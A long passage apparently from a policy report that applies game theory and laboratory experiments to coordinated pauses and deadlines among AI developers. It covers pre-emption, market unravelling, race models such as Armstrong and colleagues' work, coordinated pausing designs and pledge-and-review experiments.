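If A expects B to wait until month 12, A can launch in month 11 and get 13 instead of 10. If B sees this coming, it will launch in month 10 and get 12 rather than the 6 it would get by going second. A can then launch in month 9 for 11, and so on back through the year. The undercutting stops in month 4, when going first is also worth 6. Going first in month 3 is worth only 5, so each firm would rather go second. One firm launches in month 4, the other follows, and both get 6 instead of the 10 they would have had if both had waited until month 12.

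Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that the threat of pre-emption makes two rivals' payoffs equal, as in month 4 of the example, but that both firms may still adopt late, together, if the gain from going first is small enough. In the example, a penalty of 4 on the first firm to break the date would reduce the value of launching in month 11 from 13 to 9. Each firm would then prefer to wait, provided it trusted the other. Waiting is worth 10 to A if B also waits, and 6 if B launches just before month 12, so A must be at least 75 per cent sure that B will wait to pass up the 9. Without that trust, the firms still undercut each other's dates, but they stop at month 8 instead of month 4.

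Firms will undercut each other all the way back to month 4 only if each is certain of what the other will do. Without the penalty, a firm in month 10 can launch now and get 12, or wait a month and get 13 if its rival also waits and 6 if it doesn't. It should launch now if it thinks the chance of its rival launching in the meantime is more than 14 per cent. That threshold is 33 per cent in month 6 and 50 per cent in month 5. A slight suspicion can therefore break an agreement near its end, but only a strong one would bring the launch forward to the spring.

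Fudenberg and Tirole's equal payoffs need not occur when more than two firms compete. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, find that strong competition among the later firms can reduce the incentive to move first. If the second firm has to hurry to stay ahead of the third, the first will have little time alone in the market, and two or more firms may move at the same time. A company that expects its rivals to match a new model within weeks has less reason to break a pause than one that expects a year's lead.

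### Why hiring dates unravel

In unravelling, transactions move earlier and earlier as parties pre-empt one another. Roth and Xing (1994), in *Jumping the Gun*, describe it in several dozen markets, including those for medical interns and law clerks. In several of these markets, employers and recruits came to sign contracts as much as two years before the work began. Unlike an early launch, which one firm can choose alone, an early contract requires both the employer and the recruit to gain from signing early.

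One of Roth and Xing's examples has three firms and three students. The student who finishes top of the class will be worth 4 to any firm, the second 2 and the third 1. Every student values a job at the first firm at 10, at the second at 9 and at the third at 1. If everyone waits for the final grades, the top student goes to the first firm and the second firm gets a student worth 2.

Before the grades are known, the front-runner has a two-thirds chance of finishing top and a one-sixth chance of each lower place. Hiring her early is worth 3.17 on average to the second firm, compared with 2 if it waits. She would get 9 for certain by accepting its offer and 8.33 on average by waiting, so both want to sign early. The first firm would have hired the top student if everyone had waited. With the second firm ready to sign early, it can expect only 2.67 by waiting and 3.17 by making the front-runner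 an early offer of its own. It therefore makes the offer, although it would have preferred that neither firm made one.

Some participants gain from unravelling in this example. In another of Roth and Xing's examples, where students don't yet know which kind of work will suit them, unravelling leaves all six participants worse off. The firms' expected payoffs fall from 10, 7 and 7 to 7.4, 6.6 and 6.6.

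The second firm's plan works only if the front-runner must answer before she can hear from the first firm, and must then stand by her answer. Niederle and Roth (2004), in *Market Culture*, compared a dozen markets and found that early hiring tends to occur where both conditions hold. Employers there make "exploding" offers, which expire before the applicant can consider others, and applicants do not go back on an acceptance. The markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence, but a laboratory experiment by the same researchers supports the same conclusion.

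An employer can also use an expiring offer to push down pay. Suppose a student is worth 10 to firm A, 8 to firm B and 5 to firm C. On the normal hiring date, A has to pay her 8 to outbid B, and B gets nothing. B can instead offer her 6 early and make clear that it will not bid again if she refuses. Without B in the bidding, she would earn only 5, so she accepts. B gains 2, and she ends up at a firm where her work is worth 2 less. Roth and Xing prove that when a single rival's bid keeps someone's pay up in this way, and there is little doubt about how good each candidate will turn out to be, everyone waiting is not an equilibrium.

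### Insurance and the fear of a rush

Early contracts can also be insurance. Li and Rosen (1998), in *Unraveling in Matching Markets*, model recruits and firms that sign before they know how productive the recruits will be. Signing early protects both sides against later bad news, but it also produces some poor matches. They find that unravelling is more likely when there are few applicants, when few of those look promising, and when applicants differ widely.

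*Self-fulfilling Early Contracting Rush* (Li and Suen, 2003) extends this model to firms that are also unsure of their own needs. By the normal hiring date, either good recruits are scarce and take the whole gain from a match, or good jobs are scarce and the firms take it. If a match is worth 100 and both outcomes are equally likely, a cautious recruit may accept 45 now instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, and a cautious firm may be glad to pay it. Both sides want this insurance most when they expect a balanced market. If everyone knows that recruits will be scarce, the recruits have nothing to insure against and will ask for more than any firm wants to pay. If neither side minds risk, nobody in the model signs early.

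The same market can settle into an equilibrium with few early contracts or one with many, depending on what people expect. Nobody gains by offering an early contract when few people expect them, but others follow once many do. Li and Suen suggest that this is why some reforms work for a while and then collapse. *A competitive theory of equilibrium and disequilibrium unravelling in two-sided matching* (Suen, 2000) argues that mediocre firms have the strongest incentive to offer early contracts if firms do not mind risk. For an agreement among competitors, this suggests watching mid-ranked firms at least as closely as the leader, which may be content to wait.

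In *Strategic complementarities and unraveling in matching markets*, Echenique and Pereyra (2016) calculate how each early move makes waiting less attractive. In their model, hospitals and doctors can pair off at random now or wait until everyone's quality is known. With ten of each, waiting is worth 38.5 to a hospital if all the others wait, and pairing off now is worth 30.25. The value of waiting falls to 37.0 if five other pairs pair off early, and to 33.6 if eight do. If a ninth does, waiting has no advantage, because the last hospital has only one doctor left to choose.

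A rush starts in this model because some hospitals are impatient. If every degree of patience is equally likely, about 79 per cent of the ten hospitals would go early even if they expected all the others to wait. Their early moves give the more patient hospitals a reason to go early too, and in the only symmetric equilibrium all ten do. Because so many hospitals are impatient from the start, the model is more useful for understanding how early moves spread than for estimating how many firms would move first.

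### Why a rule about dates is not enough

When a market unravels, its members usually agree on a date before which nobody may make an offer. Roth and Xing found that many participants ignored or circumvented such dates, and that those who obeyed were soon at a disadvantage. The NCAA, which runs US college sports, had considerable power to punish offenders but gave up trying to stop football bowl games from inviting teams before a set date.

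Even if everyone respects a date one year, it can fail the next. Applicants hold their offers until the last minute in the hope of a better one, so most decisions come at once. An employer turned down by its first choice may then find that its next dozen candidates have already accepted other jobs, so the following year it tries to reach agreements with candidates before the date.

A date rule doesn't change what a firm gains by moving early. Li and Rosen find that a ban on early contracts hurts the firms, which would have to obey it, and helps the less promising applicants. Flexible pay doesn't solve this either, since Roth, in *Marketplace Institutions Related to the Timing of Transactions*, reports unravelling in markets where pay is competitive. Letting firms buy their way out of bad early contracts removes the poor matches, but firms still always sign the more promising applicants early,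 according to *Unraveling in Assignment Markets*, the working-paper version of Li and Rosen's article.

American graduate schools use a rule that does reduce the gain from moving early. Over 350 universities have adopted a resolution that lets a student who accepts an offer of financial support before 15 April withdraw by that date. A department that demands an early answer therefore cannot be sure of keeping the student, and Niederle and Roth report that early matches seem uncommon in this market. Competitors with a shared launch date could copy the rule by letting customers cancel any contract signed before the date. This would help only if the firms were racing for customers, and would do little about a race for technical knowledge.

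Other markets have replaced individual offers with a clearing house, to which employers and applicants send ranked lists. The result is stable if no employer and applicant would both rather have each other than the partners they were given. By 1994, Roth and Xing had not seen any market abandon a clearing house that produced stable results and had high participation from the start. But in their example with three students, the second firm gains by moving early even though the final match is stable. Some markets with a clearing house have started to unravel again through summer internships, which employers use to pick recruits before the official match.

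To help a market recover, Roth and Xing suggest first running its clearing house at an early date, when many people are already making deals, and moving it later once most have joined. Companies agreeing on a pause could likewise begin with a short one that most of them would observe anyway, and lengthen it as they came to trust each other.

Some markets do not unravel into earlier and earlier hiring. Economics departments could hire professors years before they finish their doctorates, but a researcher is hard to judge that early, and a department that misses a good candidate can hire someone more senior later. Similarly, when moving early is risky and latecomers can catch up, AI companies are less tempted to break an agreement to wait until a set date.

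### The war of attrition

A standards committee can miss its date even though every member wants a standard. Suppose two firms each want the committee to adopt their own technology. The winner will get a payoff of 10 and the loser 6, and each month without a standard lowers both payoffs by 1. Either firm can end the dispute by conceding, but each would rather the other did. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

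A firm that holds out for another month loses 1 for a chance of gaining 4, so holding out is worthwhile only if its rival has at least a one-in-four chance of conceding that month. In the symmetric equilibrium, both firms concede at this rate, because B would hold out for certain if A were more likely to concede and would concede at once if A were less likely to. When concessions can come at any moment, the dispute lasts two months on average. The average prize is 8 and each firm loses 2 to the delay, so each can expect 6, no more than if it had conceded on the first day.

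Tossing a coin at the start would give each firm 8 on average. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, find that an immediate random choice can do better than a war of attrition, but not always, because a firm with a better technology may have more to gain and hold out longer, so the delay helps the committee pick the better proposal. They also find that a neutral party with no special knowledge can sometimes improve on both methods by breaking a deadlock. If the two firms know that a chair will toss a coin after one month, waiting for the toss is worth 7 to each and conceding only 6, so neither gives way before then, and the dispute lasts one month instead of two.

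Reducing what the firms have at stake also shortens the delay. If the winner got 9 and the loser 7, the average delay would fall to one month. Farrell and Simcoe's analysis concerns committees whose members cannot pay each other or settle on a compromise. If the winner got 10 and the loser 6, but the winner could pay the loser 2, both would end up with 8 and have no reason to delay.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares negotiation in a committee with a market in which each firm makes an irreversible choice without talking to the others. The market works if one firm goes first and the others follow, but two firms may commit to incompatible technologies at the same time. In the paper's simple model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the delay.

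Farrell and Saloner find that a mixed system, in which committee members may also move on their own while talks continue, does better than a committee alone. A firm that commits to a technology can end a deadlock, because its rival may prefer following to being left incompatible. If several companies had spent a year arguing over a common audit standard, one might settle the matter by adopting and publishing a version. An agreement to wait, however, would fail if members were free to move on their own.

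### Why one firm sets an earlier deadline

A firm may announce an earlier deadline than its rivals because it can finish more cheaply. If its engineers have already replaced most of an unsafe component, the last stage costs little and the announcement brings some goodwill. The firm may also sell the replacement component, in which case it gains when others hurry, and its own early switch advertises the product. This motive is at least possible for Cloudflare, which sells internet security services and brought forward its own encryption deadline.

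An early date can also signal quality, if careless firms would find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose finishing early costs a careful firm 3 and a careless one 8, and customers will pay 5 more to a firm they believe to be careful. The careful firm gains 2 by finishing early and the careless one would lose 3, so customers can correctly infer that a firm that finishes early is careful. If finishing early cost the careless firm only 4, both would do it and customers would learn nothing. Announcing a date costs almost nothing, so the signal comes mostly from meeting it, or from whatever the firm would lose by missing it.

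Liability is another possible reason. A firm that knows of a danger and has a remedy may fear that a court would hold each further month of delay against it. Its lawyers might want the work done as soon as possible but prefer to say little about it, because plaintiffs could quote a public date that the firm missed.

The least friendly motive for setting an early date is to raise rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses this strategy as a way to exclude competitors. If a safety step adds 2 per customer to A's costs and 5 to B's, B may have to raise its price by 4. A can then raise its own price by 4 and earn 2 more per customer, as long as few customers leave. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) summarises the argument that this strategy is more credible than selling at a loss to ruin a competitor, because it can be profitable in the short run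 and the rival need not leave the market. The paper traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Oliver Williamson on wage negotiations, prompted by a case against an American mining firm. A's early date raises B's costs only if B is forced to follow it, for example because a regulator or a large customer adopts the date for everyone.

These motives lead to different behaviour before the announcement and after a rival catches up.

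| Motive | Before the early date | When a rival matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | The firm's own cost of finishing falls | The firm does little |
| A product to sell | The product is ready for sale | The firm is pleased if the rival bought the product |
| Signal of quality | Customers cannot judge quality for themselves | The firm looks for a new way to stand out |
| Liability | A lawsuit, a court ruling or an insurer's demand | The firm does little |
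| Raising rivals' costs | The firm lobbies to make its date binding on all | The firm objects if the rival found a cheap method |

A firm may lobby for a binding date because it wants to raise its rivals' costs, because it has a product to sell them, or because it fears the danger. Lobbying alone doesn't show which. A better test is whether the firm helps its rivals meet the date cheaply. A firm with either of the first two motives would lose money by publishing its tools for free or supporting an exemption for a cheaper method that is just as safe. An investigator could tell those two motives apart by looking at where the profit comes from. A seller profits from rivals buying its product, while a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit even if they buy nothing from it, because the rivals' prices go up.

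## Models of races between AI developers

The games in the last two sections are not specific to AI. AI developers differ from most competitors in that one of them could cause a disaster that ruins them all. Several researchers have built models in which each developer weighs this danger against the value of winning. Their results differ on whether rivals can slow down together and whether knowing more about each other helps.

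### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

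Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. It also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, that is, when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Two such teams take no risks at all. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

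| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities all raise the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the second team gives up trying to overtake it. With enmity at *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead in capability runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 per cent risk.

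But knowing rivals' capabilities or adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if the teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they also know each other's. At *µ* = 4 with the same enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent when each knows only its own capability, because a weak team is less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that extra competitors can make each laboratory more cautious, so that it puts a smaller share of its computing power into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

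In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond if a rival takes less care. The model therefore shows how strong the temptation to take risks would be without an agreement, but not whether an agreement would last.

In the same model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning a race to use a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise the risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are evenly matched have more reason to cut corners.

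A state that is behind may also gamble by using a risky technology before it has caught up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this can happen when the rivalry is intense, but not when the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could help, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by leaving.

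### Pledges and penalties

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of rounds to win a market. Safe developers spend more each round and move more slowly than unsafe ones, who risk a disaster that harms only themselves.

As an example, take a prize of 120 that a safe developer can reach in 12 rounds and an unsafe one in 8, and ignore the cost of safety. Two safe developers each expect half the prize over 12 rounds, or 5 a round. An unsafe developer gets 15 a round against a safe one, which gets nothing, and 7.5 against another unsafe one. The risk of disaster reduces both of the unsafe payoffs:

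| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

At a 50 per cent risk the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 80 per cent it is an assurance game. At 20 per cent, both developers do better by racing. A regulator that fines every unsafe developer 8 per round would make both play safe in all three cases. Their payoffs would rise from 3.75 to 5 at the 50 per cent risk, but fall from 6 to 5 at the 20 per cent risk.

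*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes fining only those who break a pledge. In the example, two developers facing a 50 per cent risk would both want a binding agreement to be safe, and the fine would stop either from breaking it. At 20 per cent they would make no pledge and keep their 6. The paper claims that voluntary commitments backed by sanctions produce socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario of a short race, but it does not claim this for long races, where the prize is worth little per round and ordinary costs and income matter more to developers.

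The case against blanket fines assumes that a disaster harms only the developer. At the 20 per cent risk, racing earns the two developers a combined 2 more per round than safety does. If the average harm to other people were greater than that, the regulator would be right to fine both developers. With the most capable AI systems, the feared disaster would harm other people too, so voluntary pledges would have to cover risks that the developers themselves might be happy to take.

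### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing while the other continues makes it less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

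The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) show how either could be right. Two players each choose between a moratorium, which is completely safe, and a race, which is 85 per cent safe. A player scores 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose a disaster is worth 0 to both, the players start even, and racing alone raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If *W* is 0.3, a player scores 0.85 when both pause and 0.81 when it races alone, so it would rather join a pause. If *W* is 0.6, it scores 0.70 when both pause and 0.73 when it races alone, so it would rather race while the other pauses.

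With these numbers, the players face a prisoner's dilemma when *W* is above about 0.47 and an assurance game when it is between about 0.21 and 0.47. Below about 0.21, each would pause even if its rival raced. Two governments that agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about which game they are playing, if one thinks the winner will dominate the world and the other doesn't. The model also assumes that both sides accept the figure of 85 per cent, which is at least as hard to agree on as *W*.

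*The Manhattan Trap* points out that verification does not change the payoffs. If each side wants to pause provided the other does, inspectors only need to show each side that the other has paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even when the other pauses, so somebody must also punish breaches of the agreement.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate: greater trust that the others will cooperate, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

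A prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game only if companies gain more from cooperating together or less from exploiting a rival. Trust alone cannot make that change. Once the companies are in an assurance game, all five factors help them cooperate. In the first section's example, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the right direction lowers the confidence a company needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-half.

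Askell and her colleagues suggest that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those who meet safety standards. Joint research could increase what companies gain by cooperating, and oversight could give them better reasons to trust each other.

### Three models of slowing down together

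Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. With the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing when the risk of disaster is between 5 and 10 per cent a year. This range assumes that one time unit is ten years and that the risk is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

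Within that range, pacing depends on how long a firm can hide its progress. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that it keeps even if its rival finds out and starts racing too. At a risk of 9 per cent a year, pacing can last if detection takes up to about six years, but at 6 per cent the limit is only about ten months. These figures assume that both firms know how far safety research has come and how dangerous it is to go beyond it, which real companies can only guess.

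*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at the same speed until they stop permanently. The danger ends once both have stopped, but each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. In the main numerical example, if one unit of time is taken as a year, a continuing race leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth only 1.18 times.

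Suppose each firm sees an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. Stopping at once is worth 1.51 to a firm if a willing rival does the same. Racing until it learns that its rival has stopped is worth 1.46 if the news takes three years on average and 1.65 if it takes one. At the shorter delay, both firms therefore wait for each other and neither stops. With these numbers, the firms can stop together when the average delay is longer than about 28 months, but they always race to disaster when it is between 7 and 28 months. Below 7 months, a firm gains by stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their results would change if firms could start again after stopping.

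*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to absorb as the gap narrows. The leader can therefore pause alone for a short time without being caught.

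During a joint pause, both countries keep adding chips. If the follower broke the pause after two years, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would have less time to respond, so deterring a breach would take more monitoring, until the monitoring cost more than the pause was worth. In Gan's example, the pause reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. If both countries also do matched, verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months instead of 18.9. All these limits depend on assumed national payoffs and on a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The shrinking response time is more believable than any particular limit, and it suggests that two countries should not agree to a long pause unless their monitoring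 will improve during it. Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause.

### Designs for coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a failed test triggers a pause. According to Lawfare, the scheme has five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses further work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

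The scheme has several versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. In the version with a mutual auditor, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), each developer makes its own agreement with the same outside auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or a rival's has failed. Each version needs trust at a different step:

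| Version | Why developers pause | Where they need trust |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer must admit that its model failed |
| Collective agreement | A promise to each other | Rivals must test honestly and admit that their models are similar |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one auditor | Developers must show the auditor every model |
| Legal requirement | The law | The regulator must find hidden projects |

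All four also depend on trust at the end, when someone has to decide whether the danger is under control. The developer whose model failed probably knows the most about the problem, but it also has the most to gain from declaring it solved.

The most advanced developer is likely to fail a dangerous capability test first. Rivals with similar models must then stop too, but a company a year behind may have no similar model and can keep working. The leader therefore has a reason not to look too hard for dangers. *Response to Coordinated Pausing* similarly objects that developers who fear falling behind will join only if they see a clear reason to take that risk. Requiring a test of every model above a certain size would make it harder for the leader to avoid discovering dangers, though someone would still have to check that it had declared all its models.

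### When transparency helps

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that seeing rivals' progress makes pacing easier. The results differ because of when developers can act on what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, so a firm tempted to race knows its rival will respond once it finds out.

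*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can respond to each other's decisions but can't restart once they stop. A firm that doubts its rival will stop at all wants the rival to stop first, and it loses less by waiting if it learns of the rival's decision sooner. A company that can resume work risks less by pausing first, so this reluctance is probably weaker for a three-month pause than for an agreement to dismantle data centres.

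Publishing research has a different effect from revealing how advanced it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The same openness would help developers outside any agreement.

In a joint pause, the most useful thing to know is whether a rival has stopped work, but inspectors who check this may also learn how strong the rival is. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, ideal verification would reveal only whether a state is complying. The paper cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms treaties often fail because inspections reveal either too little to reassure the other side or too much to be safe. It suggests that states could still accept imperfect inspections for superintelligence. Gan accounts for the resources monitoring uses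 but not the secrets it exposes, so 18.9 months may be too optimistic for countries that guard their laboratories closely.

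## Laboratory experiments on thresholds, pledges and timing

Economists have tested parts of this theory on students playing for real money. Two kinds of game come close to a joint timetable. In a collective-risk game, a group must pay a certain total into a shared fund by the last round or probably lose its money. This resembles a completion deadline. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player must keep resisting the temptation to defect until the game ends, which is closer to a waiting date.

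### Reaching a total by the last round

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experimental game that tested whether people will reach a shared target if each of them suffers when the group misses it. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of that game to study inequality and promises. The 240 participants, all students at the University of Magdeburg, played in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50 per cent chance that the whole group would lose everything.

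A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half the groups it took €2 a round from every player. In the others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players entered round 4 with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. In half the groups of each kind, players also announced what they planned to pay, once before round 4 and again after round 7, but these pledges were not binding.

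| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pledges seem to have helped, but with only ten groups per condition, even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Players largely kept their pledges. Unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

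Inequality made the target harder to reach because the poor had no financial reason to pay an equal share. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player ended with €26, against an average of €20 if nobody paid more. A poor player could expect €14 either way. In the successful groups the rich paid more in those rounds, and by the end rich and poor had each contributed about €20. In the failing groups the rich had contributed €12.83 each and the poor €18.17, a total of €93 a group, which gave no protection. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should pay more, 90 per cent of the poor agreed but only 62 per cent of the rich.

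Rich players in successful groups also paid more in round 4, their first free choice. They averaged €3.17, while rich players in failing groups averaged €2.06. But Tavoni and colleagues did not assign anyone to move first, and players who are generous in round 4 are probably generous later too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of paying early from the generosity of the players who did. It therefore does not show that a leading company can bring its rivals along by finishing its share early.

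### Known and unknown thresholds

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a similar game with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05, but if the total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

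Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. An equal share of 15 chips cost each student €6. If all ten gave 15, each ended with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything. If the other nine had given their share, a student who gave nothing would save €6 but lose €15.75, so this was an assurance game with a large reward for cooperating.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel picked it after they had contributed. Above 100 chips, each chip cut the risk of falling short by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to every student on top of the usual €0.05. A €1 chip was therefore worth €0.20 to the student who bought it and €2 to the group, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Full cooperation was still worth €30 per student, nearly as much as with a known threshold.

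| Group average, in chips | Threshold known | Threshold unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Total pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Total contributed | 151 | 77 |

Barrett and Dannenberg also ran both versions with a loss of uncertain size, between €10 and €20, and this made little difference. Including these groups, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, while all 20 that did not know it suffered the loss. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but failed, one student had given far less than promised.

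Students who didn't know the threshold pledged more than those who did, but gave half as much. In the groups in the right-hand column, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent where the threshold was known. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they saw proposals partly as a way to get others to contribute.

AI companies are closer to the students who didn't know the threshold, because nobody can say how much safety work is enough. A generous pledge is weak evidence when the threshold is unknown. The companies could write a definite pass mark into their timetable, such as a fixed list of tests, instead of the loosely defined "critical areas" of the December accord. But a known threshold worked in the laboratory because every student lost money as soon as the group missed it. Companies that miss a pass mark they chose themselves face no such loss unless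 a regulator, an insurer or their customers penalize them.

### Does review change what people do?

A later experiment, reported in Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), tested whether players keep their promises better when others judge them. It put 195 students in groups of five, with 20 chips each, an unknown threshold between 50 and 100, and a loss of €20 for missing it. The players chose a target, made pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they gave the grades before the first contribution, between the two, or after the second. The grades did not affect payments.

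Review raised the students' promises much more than their contributions. With an early or a late review, they proposed group targets about 13 chips higher. Higher targets went with higher pledges, and higher pledges with slightly higher contributions, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no direct effect of review on contributions. Groups with an early or midway review did not contribute significantly more than groups without one. Groups with a late review contributed 19 per cent more, enough to cut the average risk of a loss from 84 to 62 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. The late review came after the last contribution, so any effect it had came from students knowing they would be graded.

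The grades show a drawback of reviewing early. Before anyone had contributed, students gave better grades to those who pledged more, because pledges were the only information they had. At the midway review, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, students who had pledged more got worse grades than those who had pledged less and contributed the same amount. A review held soon after companies sign a timetable would probably reward ambitious announcements in the same way, so companies would do better to schedule the review for just after the deadline and announce it in advance.

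One or two free riders, meaning students who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, were usually enough to make a group fail. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, and so were certain to lose, had 1.66 free riders on average, compared with 0.09 in the eleven groups that gave at least 75. Other students cut their contributions once they saw a free rider. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that talking helped cooperative players keep cooperating when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on free riders.

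Review may work better when it has consequences beyond grades, which were all that Barrett and Dannenberg's students could give. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which groups of six students paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. They gave substantially more when they paid under a pseudonym that the others could recognise in a second game, where a good reputation brought help.

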